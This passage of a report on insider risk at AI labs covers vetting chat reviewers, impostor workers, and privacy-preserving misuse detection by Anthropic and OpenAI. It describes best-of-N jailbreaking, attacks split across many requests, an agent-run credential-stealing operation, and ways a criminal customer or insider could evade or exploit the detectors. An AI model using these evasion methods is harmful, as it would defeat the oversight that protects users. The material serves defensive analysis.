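US law bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants or test staff. The Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008) explains that the ban includes devices used to judge honesty from stress in the voice. One exception lets an employer polygraph an employee it reasonably suspects of involvement in a workplace incident that caused a financial loss. A lab should get legal advice before buying software marketed as a way to tell whether an applicant is lying.

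EU data protection law allows an employer to process criminal records only under official control or where EU or national law permits it, so the rules differ between countries. A lab with reviewers in Dublin and Berlin may need two vetting procedures. An applicant's consent rarely makes a check lawful, because someone who needs the job is not really free to refuse.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access to the parameters of unreleased models, according to Security Management's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers*. That measure does not cover a reviewer who can read users' chats but cannot access the models' parameters. The code is also voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways, according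 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### What a government clearance adds

A security clearance, which makes someone eligible to see classified information, requires a much deeper investigation. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, describe how it works in the US:

1. An agency makes a conditional job offer and sponsors the applicant.
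2. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire and may have to give fingerprints.
3. The agency checks credit, citizenship and law enforcement records, and may allow temporary access at this point.
4. An investigator verifies the answers and may interview the applicant and people who know them.
5. A trained official, called an adjudicator, weighs the whole file and makes a decision.
6. Software then keeps checking the person against seven kinds of information, including foreign travel, credit and suspicious financial activity.

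Applicants cannot start the security clearance process themselves, and the job must involve classified information or be one the government considers sensitive. A lab therefore can't simply obtain clearances for its chat reviewers.

Gekker and colleagues argue that AI labs now face threats similar to those defence contractors face, and that commercial background checks are too weak to address them. These checks cannot identify an applicant's contacts with foreign intelligence or vulnerability to blackmail, and one compromised insider could take years of research in minutes. They suggest either extending security clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles or using parts of the clearance process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. The experts they consulted ranked the idea tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance.

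Their two main examples show that ordinary checks fail, but not that a clearance at hiring would have worked. One is North Korean workers who got US jobs with stolen identities. A deeper look into the stolen identity would not have told employers who was really doing the work. The other is a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. US prosecutors said he began copying files about three years after Google hired him, so even a thorough investigation before he was hired might have found nothing.

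Clearances have also failed to stop patient spies. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow on and off for two decades before his arrest in 2001. Delaney and colleagues would accept thorough vetting as evidence that a lab has reduced insider risk, but they warn that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate it, particularly the risk from foreign agents.

### Workers hired under false identities

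North Korea uses skilled technology workers to earn money abroad despite sanctions. They apply for remote jobs under false or stolen identities, often with help from people in the employer's country.

Three men in the US pleaded guilty to helping overseas workers get jobs under the men's names, according to the Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*. The men helped the workers get through the employers' vetting, which included video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. When an employer sent a laptop, the man whose name was on the application installed software that let the worker control it from abroad, so the worker appeared to the employer to be at the man's home address. The three men received at least $59,000 between them of the roughly $1.28 million the companies paid in salaries.

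The background checks failed because they examined a real person with a real history, and then somebody else did the job.

A larger scheme used the identities of at least 80 people to get jobs at more than 100 US companies. An overseas conspirator in the scheme also took technical data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI equipment, including files subject to arms export controls (Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*).

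*Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* (Zorz, 2026) reports figures from Material Security, which tracked suspected North Korean personas seeking jobs at organisations it monitors. Over one year, 2,429 personas made contact, 1,100 reached an interview or a later stage, and 27 reached onboarding. Onboarding here includes offer letters and background checks, so some of the 27 may never have started work. The count also leaves out any impostors Material did not recognise, and it may include some genuine applicants.

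About 41% of the personas appeared at more than one organisation, and one appeared at 19. A lab that looks only at its own applicants will miss that pattern, so labs have good reason to warn one another about false identities. At one company where a persona reached onboarding, 68% of roughly 400,000 files with Social Security numbers were open to every company account or to anyone with a link, so anyone hired under a false identity could have read them once they had a login.

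Most of these applicants have sought engineering jobs, but they now also target healthcare, sales and marketing, according to a report by the security firm Huntress described in TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes*. They could easily target remote review work next, so a lab should not limit strict identity checks to engineers.

The lab needs to confirm that the person it checked is the person doing the work. An employee can meet each new reviewer, compare their face with an identity document, and hand over the laptop and security key. An accomplice could still attend that meeting and then connect the laptop to a device that lets someone abroad control it. Unannounced video calls during shifts would catch some of these arrangements, though face-swapping software makes the calls less reliable. Having reviewers work in a supervised office would prevent nearly all such arrangements.

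### How many innocent people a screen flags

Verifying a person's identity is much easier than predicting whether they will betray the lab. Because few people do, even a fairly good test would flag more innocent people than real threats.

The standard example comes from a review of the polygraph by a committee of the US National Academies. A polygraph records breathing, sweating and other bodily responses while someone answers questions. Fienberg (2002), in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, the committee chair's statement on the findings, described a hypothetical agency that tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The agency can make the test more or less sensitive:

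| Setting | Spies caught | Spies missed | Innocent people who fail | Share of those failing who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | About 1,600 | 0.5% |
| Less sensitive | 2 | 8 | About 40 | 5% |

With the sensitive setting, about 1,600 people fail, and the agency has to find eight of the ten spies among them. The other two spies pass. The other setting spares most innocent employees but misses eight of the ten spies. Screening is difficult because the guilty are so rare, which is also the problem with alerts from a misuse detector.

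These figures are optimistic about the polygraph. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council committee's full report, notes that they assume the test is more accurate than it is likely to be in practice and that no spy tries to beat it. The committee found that the same conclusions apply to any screening method of similar accuracy, so a lab should expect the same problem from a questionnaire or a software "risk score".

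A team of 300 reviewers with the same proportion of spies would probably have none, but about 48 honest people would still fail at the sensitive setting.

Failing the same test is much stronger evidence of guilt when half the people who take it are guilty, as might be true of suspects in a criminal case. Among 10,000 such suspects, about 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones would fail, so 83% of those who failed would be guilty. The most intrusive inquiries therefore make more sense after a specific concern has arisen than as a routine test for everyone.

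Ordinary warning signs have the same weakness. Suppose three of the 300 reviewers would take a bribe, and 40% of people who would take one have large debts, compared with 10% of everyone else. Rejecting everyone with large debts would then exclude about 30 people who would not take a bribe and probably one of the three who would. Debt can be a good reason to offer someone help or ask a question, but a poor reason on its own to turn them down.

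### What a check at hiring could have caught

The North Korean workers are the clearest case for better checks at hiring, because they intended to deceive the employer from the start. Most other well-known insiders would probably have passed them. Public accounts mention no earlier record that would have exposed the bribed TaskUs agents, the Twitter employees accused of helping Saudi Arabia or the Ring employee who watched women's videos. The Twitter staff who gave their logins to callers in 2020 were honest, so a character check wouldn't have helped.

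Two recent cases at AI labs are harder to judge. For the OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026, much depends on when his alleged contact with a member of the Saudi royal family began. The contractor linked to the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview worked for another company, and it is unclear what checks that company had made.

Martin and Mercer think insiders can do the most harm when a capable outsider, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs them. Since most known insiders turn after joining, a lab should put at least as much effort into vetting staff in the years after hiring as in the weeks before it.

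### Repeat checks and reports from staff

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), meant to protect AI labs from the most capable states, proposes repeat checks on staff. It sorts jobs into five levels by access to the most powerful models and critical infrastructure. Labs would recheck staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and also when someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring raises a concern.

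Repeat checks can reveal a new conviction or, where the law allows a credit check, a sudden financial crisis, but they are unlikely to reveal a bribe. They may also come too late, since the alleged thefts in Indore had gone on for only a few months when TaskUs caught an agent. In a case like that, a lab would learn more, and sooner, if another agent reported being offered money.

Suppose a criminal approaches ten reviewers, who each decide independently whether to report it. If each has a 5% chance of reporting, the lab has about a 40% chance of hearing about the approach. If each has a 30% chance, the lab's chance rises to about 97%. Once it receives a report, the lab can warn the team and look more closely at recent account views.

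Reviewers are more likely to report when someone approaches them if reporting is quick and they won't get into trouble for answering the first message. They need to know what to report, such as an offer of money for a screenshot or a new friend who keeps asking about a particular user. The lab should also protect anyone who reports a colleague and tell them that it acted, without revealing private details.

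Staff should declare users they know, second jobs, investments in rival companies and other conflicts of interest. Thiergart and colleagues would restrict second jobs and require staff to report foreign contacts from the third of their five levels upwards, and would also require notice of travel from the fourth. Requiring a reviewer with family abroad to report every foreign contact would be absurd. It is better to ask about contacts who want information or favours connected with the job. Most declarations should lead to a simple adjustment, such as reassigning a case.

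### Helping staff under strain

The US control catalogue that Thiergart and colleagues build on cites "compelling evidence" that ongoing resentment and conflicts with coworkers often precede some types of insider crime. These signs are far more common than such crime, so managers should respond by talking to the person and fixing what they can.

Safety reviewers may have additional reasons to struggle, since they spend their days reading about violence and abuse. A lab can give them regular breaks from the worst material, confidential counselling, and emergency loans when they are short of money. Counsellors should not share what staff tell them with the security team unless somebody is in danger. If asking for help automatically led to a loss of access, people would hide their problems, and those who needed money would have fewer alternatives to a criminal's bribe.

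It is unclear how much such support reduces misuse, but it is reasonable to offer it to people who do distressing work, even if it prevents no bribes.

### When someone leaves or changes role

The most reliable way to remove a person's access on the day they leave is to connect the staff register to the login system. Recording a departure then ends all of that person's access at once, along with the access of any AI agents working for them. For a dismissal, access should end while the manager is telling the employee.

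The weak point is often a person or account missing from the register. Contractors may appear only in their own employer's records, and some tools have separate passwords that the main login system does not control. If 120 reviewers leave in a year and the lab fails to remove access for 2% of them, two or three former staff will still have access to private chats. Comparing the list of working accounts with the list of current reviewers each week would find them.

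When someone changes roles, the lab should remove all of their old access and then grant what the new job needs. If a manager instead chooses which old permissions to remove, they will usually keep any they are unsure about.

People who have resigned may work for weeks before they leave. Most remain trustworthy, but ordinary discipline will soon no longer apply to them, and a mistake made on their last day is hard to correct. The lab can move them to routine cases and remove their ability to act on prominent accounts. A rule like this could have prevented the deactivation of Donald Trump's Twitter account in 2017.

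When employees or contractors leave, the lab should remind them that their duty of confidentiality continues and give them a contact to call if someone offers money for what they know. It should also make clear that this duty does not stop them from reporting wrongdoing to a regulator.

### Outsourced reviewers

When a lab pays another firm to review chats, it usually hands over the hiring as well. The outsourcing firm profits by filling positions quickly and cheaply, while the lab and its users bear most of the harm if a reviewer sells data. The reviewers may also feel little loyalty to a client they have never met. Martin and Mercer similarly write that the workers who help fine-tune AI systems are often poorly paid gig workers whose values are largely unknown.

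High turnover adds to the risk. If half of a 100-person review team leaves and is replaced each year, 250 people will have held those jobs within three years. With 10% turnover, the number would be 130. Each extra person has to be vetted, could be approached by a criminal, and will know how the tool works after leaving.

A recent Canadian case shows why a client should not rely on an intermediary's judgement. Canadian HR Reporter's *Suspected North Korean operatives worked for B.C. government* (2026) quotes the owner of a staffing firm hired to recruit workers as saying, "Kevin's resume was ideal for the situation." An impostor can put anything on a résumé, so a résumé that suits the job is no evidence of identity.

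The contract is the lab's main chance to set conditions. It should require at least the following:

- **Checks:** The firm vets each reviewer to the same standard as lab employees with the same access. The lab can inspect the results where the law allows, and can refuse a reviewer for a stated reason.
- **Named people:** Each reviewer has their own account, which the lab controls. The firm may not pass work to another company without the lab's agreement.
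- **Clean rooms:** Reviewers work in a supervised room without phones, cameras, paper or bags.
- **Notice:** The firm tells the lab about suspected misuse within 24 hours, and about a departure before the person's last shift ends.
- **Pay and hours:** The firm pays an agreed minimum, gives reviewers breaks and offers counselling.
- **Evidence:** The firm preserves records and lets the lab interview those involved.

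A clean room keeps reviewers from photographing the screen only if supervisors enforce the rules. Some team leaders at TaskUs allegedly joined the scheme there, so the lab should make its own unannounced visits. It should also provide a phone number that a child's school can call to reach a reviewer during a shift. Otherwise, reviewers will have an understandable reason to smuggle in a phone.

If a contracting firm must pay a fine for every dishonest reviewer it finds, it has a reason not to look for them. The contract should instead penalise late reporting and failure to carry out the agreed checks.

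Even with a good contract, the lab relies on people it does not manage. It may do better to keep the most private cases for its own staff and send contractors only cases with names and other personal details masked.

### Keeping vetting fair

The most serious objection to strict vetting is that it can lead to discrimination by nationality. A cautious security team might reject anyone born in China, Iran or Saudi Arabia and justify this as risk management. In the US, the EEOC and FTC warn that employers must apply the same standards to everyone, regardless of national origin. Even a neutral rule can be unlawful if it significantly disadvantages one group and does not accurately predict who will be reliable or safe.

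Nationality is also a poor predictor in the known cases. Ahmad Abouammo, who passed Twitter users' data to a Saudi official, was a US citizen. The two men sentenced for the larger North Korean scheme were also US citizens, and one of the three in the smaller scheme was a serving US soldier.

A foreign government can still pressure a reviewer by threatening relatives in that country. Any reviewer who fears such pressure should be able to hand over a case confidentially, without harm to their career. This protects both the reviewer and the user, and the lab doesn't have to guess from people's birthplaces who is vulnerable.

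Excluding foreign staff would also make the reviews worse, because a lab needs people who understand threats, jokes and slang in Arabic, Farsi or Mandarin, and many of these people have family abroad. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that overly restrictive personnel security can slow research and make a lab less attractive to talented people. The National Research Council raised a similar concern about polygraphs, which may drive away good candidates who fear being failed by mistake.

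Vetting by role limits the damage, because the deepest checks apply only to people whose access justifies them. The levels proposed by Thiergart and colleagues would not suit reviewers without changes, since they depend mainly on access to powerful models. Someone who can read thousands of private chats might end up near the bottom. A scheme for a safety operations team could look more like this:

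| Access | Before access | During the job |
|---|---|---|
| Masked text only | Identity and work history | Training and a reporting line |
| Full conversations | Also an identity check in person, a criminal record check where lawful, and a declaration of interests | Also yearly declarations and repeat checks |
| Exemptions, system prompts or control of the logs | Also interviews with referees and a financial check where lawful | Also a prompt review after any major change in duties or interests |

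New reviewers can train on invented cases until their checks are complete, so the lab doesn't need to rush the checks or grant early access to real chats.

Vetting is intrusive even when it is lawful. Thiergart and colleagues propose a disclosure form for all five levels, modelled on the US government's security clearance form but limited to sources that private companies may lawfully use. A blackmailer who obtained these forms could learn which staff have debts or vulnerable relatives. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on about 21.5 million people. A lab should therefore ask only for what the role requires, keep the files away from managers, and destroy them securely when the legal retention period ends.

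Vetting will inevitably produce some mistakes, so people need a way to challenge them. Under US law, an employer that plans to reject someone because of a purchased background report must first give them a copy. The person can then explain the negative information and dispute errors with the company that sold the report. A lab could extend the same rights to information it collects itself, and assign appeals to someone who did not make the original decision. It may have to withhold a source's name, but it can usually disclose enough for the person to respond. Because failing a vetting check does not prove wrongdoing, someone who loses access should be able to move to another job where possible.

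An appeal cannot correct the opposite mistake of trusting people too much because they passed. The National Research Council warned that overconfidence in a screen could lead an organisation to relax its other security measures. At a lab, a manager might let a fully vetted reviewer skip second approval or exceed the daily cap on records. Vetting should decide who may have access without exempting anyone from the limits on using it.

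## Checking for misuse of AI models without letting staff read the content

Any reviewer could sell what they read, even if the lab vets its reviewers carefully. The lab can reduce that risk by having software check conversations so that fewer people need to open them. But some misuse shows up only across many requests. To find it, the software has to compare stored conversations, and an insider may be able to read whatever the lab stores.

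Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. In one conversation, someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software. In a later one, they ask about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each conversation could pass for ordinary research, but together they may point to a planned cyberattack.

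Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords a forbidden request hundreds of times in the hope that one version gets past the safeguards. If each version has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, 300 versions have about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^300). Software that discards each request after answering it can't detect that one customer has asked nearly the same question 300 times.

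Keeping conversations for longer catches slower attacks but gives an insider more to read. If a business has 10,000 conversations a day with a model, a lab that keeps them for 30 days holds 300,000 at any time, compared with 70,000 if it keeps them for seven. But with a seven-day limit, an attacker could avoid detection by waiting eight days between steps. Anthropic chose 30 days, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the company has argued only for "a meaningful period of time", without showing that detection needs 30 days.

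### The dispute over 30-day retention

In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its strongest models for 30 days, even for businesses that had zero data retention. A bank or law firm that accepted this might have to notify its clients and rewrite contracts. Many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 as a result, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, also declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions.

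In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It still called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns of misuse across requests without giving staff access to the content. The next day Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the conversations themselves.

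Help Net Security reports that eight members of a banking security group had already spent months helping to design the new system, so OpenAI's preview probably affected the timing of Anthropic's announcement more than its content.

Anthropic also kept its claim that detection needs stored data, but changed who could hold that data. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, had described the disagreement in similar terms in August, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic has moved much closer to OpenAI's position.

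### What customers can use now

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards reached its first customers in late November, according to *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (Europa Press, 2026). It is now in public beta, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). Customers can use it through Anthropic's developer platform and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, but not yet through Microsoft's.

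While they wait for the system, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic still checks each request as it arrives, but it can't compare these customers' conversations because it doesn't store them. For selected customers and a limited time, it has accepted the same gap in detection that led it to require retention in June. This may be a reasonable risk with companies it knows well, but someone who stole one of their logins would benefit from the gap too.

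OpenAI planned to start its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. OpenAI's developer documentation now has a section on zero data retention with Private Safety Processing, which suggests that the system has moved beyond the preview. The white paper does not seem to have appeared by early December, so customers still lack a detailed public account of how the software reads content that OpenAI's staff cannot.

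### Where the content goes

| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where conversations are | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's cloud storage | On the customer's infrastructure or, in an option OpenAI was developing in August, on OpenAI's |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer, if it chooses to | The customer, when OpenAI stores the content |
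| What the automated check reads | Prompts and answers across requests | A rolling window of recent prompts and answers | Prompts and answers across related requests |
| What the lab's staff can see | Conversations opened for review | No content; Anthropic has not made clear whether staff get an alert | The type and severity of the alert |
| Who investigates an alert | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, while OpenAI decides whether to act against the account |

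Customers of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic's staff might still review content from a company that chose only its own storage, so the company should confirm in writing which of these controls it has.

When a business uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a service that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the checks and keeps the data within its own environment. The business has to trust the Amazon or Google engineers who maintain those checks.

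### What a customer-held key protects

Encryption scrambles text so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. If OpenAI stores a customer's encrypted conversations but the customer controls the key, an OpenAI employee who copies the files cannot read them, and neither can a hacker who breaks into the storage.

However, the automated check has to read the conversations, and the model has to read each prompt to answer it, so both need the text unencrypted while they work. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* warns customers not to confuse a promise that employees can't see the data with a promise that the company's systems can't. On an ordinary computer, an engineer with enough control over the machine might be able to copy the unencrypted text from its memory, no matter who holds the encryption key.

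Confidential computing is a way of processing data on hardware that keeps it hidden from the machine's operator. It can work together with a customer-held key as follows:

1. The processor sets aside a sealed area of memory and runs the checking software inside it.
2. The hardware produces a signed statement that identifies the software running there. This step is called remote attestation.
3. The customer's system compares the statement with the version that the customer has approved.
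4. If they match, it releases the key to the sealed area, and the software can read the conversations there.

Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* discusses these techniques as a way to run safety checks without routine human access. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that works on private infrastructure, but describes the subject as an open area of exploration and does not say that Private Safety Processing uses these techniques. Neither company mentioned confidential computing when it announced its system, so customers should not assume that the hardware keeps the lab's engineers out.

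*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that users of a private AI cloud must still trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring itself.

### Who can change the checking software

Tetali lists software updates among the challenges. A lab has to update its detectors often because attackers change their methods. If every customer had to inspect each new version, an urgent update might wait for weeks, and few customers would have the skills to inspect it properly. If updates took effect automatically, an insider who could publish one might add code that hides pieces of conversations in the alerts.

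Keeping alerts small and fixed in format makes it much harder to smuggle conversations out through them. Suppose an alert contains only one of 20 categories and one of five severity levels. That allows 100 possible alerts, so each can carry about 6.6 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A 2,000-character conversation might compress to about 4,000 bits, which would take around 600 alerts to send. If each alert also had room for 500 characters of free text, four alerts would be enough.

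A dishonest engineer could still use a small alert to learn a valuable fact. For example, they could set the detector to go off whenever a bank's staff mention a particular takeover target, and one alert would confirm that the bank was discussing the deal. Changes to the detector therefore need two-person approval.

### Following one flagged conversation

Suppose a thief steals a login that a bank uses for Claude, and asks the two questions in Houze's example a few days apart. With Anthropic's ordinary 30-day retention, the case might go like this:

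1. Claude answers both questions, and Anthropic stores the conversations.
2. An automated system connects the two conversations and flags them.
3. An approved Anthropic reviewer reads them, and the tool logs each view.
4. The reviewer decides whether the attack looks real and may pass the case to a colleague.

The reviewer, the colleague, and anyone who has stolen either of their logins can read the conversations. An administrator who can bypass the review tool may be able to read them too. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years under its general policy, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, so the exposure may last much longer than 30 days.

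Anthropic has also loosened its published conditions for human review. In June, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* allowed employees to read a conversation only if a flag indicated potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. The later rules drop the word "serious" and give a flag as only one example of when employees can review a conversation. The new wording may just describe existing practice more accurately, but customers now have a weaker commitment.

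With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, assuming that the bank has turned on all three controls, the same case would go differently:

1. Claude answers both questions. The conversations move to the bank's cloud storage, and Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer.
2. Automated software reads the recent conversations there and connects the two.
3. It creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains neither the prompts nor the answers, and makes it available to the bank.
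4. A security analyst at the bank opens the case, finds the conversations in the bank's own storage and reads them.
5. The analyst asks the employee who owns the login about the questions, learns that the employee did not send them, and cancels the login.

The bank's analyst, colleagues with the same access and the administrators of the bank's storage can read the conversations. A criminal could not get the conversations by bribing an Anthropic reviewer, because no reviewer has access to them. A criminal could still bribe the bank's analyst, so the bank needs its own access limits and logs. More people in total may be able to read the conversations than under ordinary retention, but they already work for the bank, whose secrets are at stake.

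Private Safety Processing would work much like this, except that OpenAI would also learn the type and severity of the alert. It could use that to decide whether to restrict the bank's account.

Courts may also be able to obtain stored conversations. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their data. It is unclear whether a court could obtain logs stored on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company.

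### Harder appeals and investigations

If OpenAI restricts a customer because of an alert, its staff can't read the conversations to check whether the alert was right, but the customer can share them in an appeal. A wrongly flagged law firm might have to choose between losing access to the model and showing OpenAI a client's confidential papers.

A customer who misused the model could edit conversations before sharing them. To guard against this, a lab could store a fingerprint of each conversation that triggered an alert, like the fingerprints that protect an audit log, and check it against what the customer shares. Neither company has announced such a feature.

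Investigating a large attack also becomes harder. Pogorelec describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. If attackers ran a similar operation through the stolen logins of ten companies, each company would see only its own alerts. Both labs want to detect misuse that spreads across accounts, but it is unclear whether their software can compare conversations that different customers store.

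The customer also has to deal with false alerts. Gogia argues that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100, and many of these companies have security teams that can do this work. Help Net Security calls the customers consulted a self-selected group of large buyers. A company with 30 employees may have nobody to read the alerts, so even correct ones would do little good.

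If only customers read the conversations, the lab also has to rely on them to report its detectors' mistakes. It could ask them to mark each alert as right or wrong, which would reveal little about the content, but a customer's busy security team might not bother.

### When the customer is the attacker

Alerting the customer works well when someone has stolen its login, because the customer wants to stop the thief and can ask its employees what happened. It works badly when the customer is responsible for the misuse. A criminal who set up a company and got access to the system would receive alerts about their own attack and could change their requests until the alerts stopped, learning how to avoid the detector.

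OpenAI has some protection against this because it receives its own signal and can restrict the account. Anthropic sends the flags to the customer, and its September announcement does not specify what happens if the customer ignores a serious one. Checks on individual requests remain in place, but they miss attacks spread over many requests.

Both companies limit their systems to eligible customers, which should keep out some criminals. A lab could also keep the most serious categories of alert for itself, or require the customer to respond to alerts within a day and suspend access if it does not. Either measure would give the lab more control without letting its staff read the conversations. But suspending a hospital's access over an unanswered false alert could do real harm, so the lab should first try to reach a second contact at the hospital.

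### Images that staff still see, and users left out

US law requires AI providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI therefore keeps images its systems flag as possible examples, and staff review them, even when the customer has zero data retention. A detector could wrongly flag a hospital's clinical photograph of a child, and an OpenAI employee might then see it. The lab has to control and log access to these images as strictly as access to flagged chats. It also has to limit who can change the detector, because an insider could make it flag other images to look at them.

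Most individual users get neither system. Private Safety Processing is for eligible businesses and developers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that data settings for ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans stay the same. Anthropic was already keeping conversations from its consumer plans under separate rules before June. Someone who tells a chatbot about an illness therefore has less protection from a prying reviewer than a bank that uses the same company's model to summarise contracts.

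Some of this difference exists because a consumer has no security team to investigate an alert, and sending it to the person who set it off would mainly warn them. But a lab could use software to close obvious false alerts before a reviewer sees them, or to show the reviewer only the relevant part of a long conversation.

According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, OpenAI has longer-term plans to encrypt ChatGPT messages on users' own devices so that no one else, "even OpenAI", can access their conversations. The model would still need to process each message to answer it, so the protection would also depend on where that happens and who can change the software there.

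## Testing the controls and proving them to outsiders

Users can't check a lab's claim that only designated staff can open chats. The lab's own managers may also be wrong about it, because a control can look sound in a policy and fail the first time someone tries to bypass it. The easiest way to find out whether a control works is to try to get around it.

### Three tests a lab can run itself

In a staged phone call, a tester rings the help desk, gives the name of a real reviewer, claims to have lost both security keys and asks for another way in. In an access test, a tester with an ordinary reviewer's account tries to open a record without a case. In a leaver check, someone lists everyone who left in the past three months and looks for any of their accounts, open sessions and AI agents that still work.

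| Test | Pass | Partial pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged call | The agent refuses and reports the call, and the security team warns other agents | The agent refuses but tells nobody | The agent resets the login or registers a new key |
| Opening a record without a case | The tool refuses, the log records the attempt, and an investigator contacts the tester within a day | The tool refuses, but nobody follows up | The record opens |
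| Leavers' access | Every account closed on the person's last day | Every account is closed now, but some stayed open for days | A former reviewer's login still works |

A lab should not treat a partial pass as good enough, because when one employee didn't fall for the call, the hackers who phoned Twitter's staff in 2020 moved on to the next.

Even 20 refused calls in a row are weaker evidence than they seem. If agents wrongly granted access on 14% of calls, the lab would still have about a 5% chance of seeing 20 refusals. A criminal who called that help desk 20 times would have about a 95% chance of getting in. The lab should therefore repeat the test through the year and measure how long a warning takes to reach the other agents.

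The access test should use an invented user, so that a failure doesn't expose a real person's chats. The tester should try every route to that user's record, including the search page, the appeals tool, the database and any AI agent that works for reviewers. Testers can check other controls the same way, by trying to restore a banned account alone, open a 51st record when the daily cap is 50, or change an entry in a test copy of the audit log.

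The longest delay in closing a departing employee's account is more informative than the average delay. Suppose 120 reviewers leave in a year, and the lab closes 119 of their accounts within an hour and the last after 60 days. The average delay is about 13 hours, but one former reviewer could read private chats for two months.

A senior person outside the safety operations team should approve each test in writing. The investigators who would respond should not know about it in advance, since the test covers them too. Managers should not punish an agent who falls for a staged call, or the next agent who falls for a real one may hide the mistake.

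Delaney and colleagues recommend a harder exercise, in which the tester plays an insider helped by a foreign intelligence service. A lab could give a skilled attacker a reviewer's working login, key and laptop, and count how many fake records the attacker can copy before anyone notices. The lab would then be measuring detection time instead of guessing it.

### What a clean sample of 300 views proves

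An auditor can also check views that have already happened. Suppose the auditor draws 300 entries at random from a year's audit log, looks at the case behind each one and finds that every view was justified. A rule of thumb called the rule of three gives an upper limit for the true rate of unjustified views, at 95% confidence:

3 ÷ 300 = 1%

If a share *p* of all views were unjustified, the chance that a sample of 300 contained none of them would be (1 − *p*)^300. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 4.9%, so a sample with no unjustified views would be unlikely if the true rate were 1% or more. The rule uses three because *e*^−3 is about 5%.

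Even one percent would be 120 unjustified views a day in the earlier example of a lab whose reviewers make 12,000 views a day. The sample makes widespread snooping unlikely, but it provides very little evidence about any one person.

Suppose one careful reviewer opens a former partner's account once a week. That makes 52 views out of about 4.4 million in a year, and a sample of 300 has about a 0.4% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to check around 250,000 views, which would take more than 8,000 hours at two minutes each.

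An auditor who checked all 4.4 million views would still miss a bribed reviewer who sells chats from assigned cases, because the reviewer had a proper reason to open each chat.

The auditor can check every entry in the small, risky groups, such as emergency overrides, views of prominent accounts and direct reads of the database, and sample the rest. This makes more sense than spreading the sample evenly across staff, which with 60 reviewers would cover only five views each. Five clean views are consistent with a reviewer misusing access up to 45% of the time.

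If one of the 300 views turns out to be unjustified, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. The auditor should be more concerned about what else the same person opened than about that percentage.

The calculation holds only if the auditor, not the lab, draws the 300 entries from the complete log. It doesn't cover engineers who read chats in ways the log doesn't record.

### Certificates and audits

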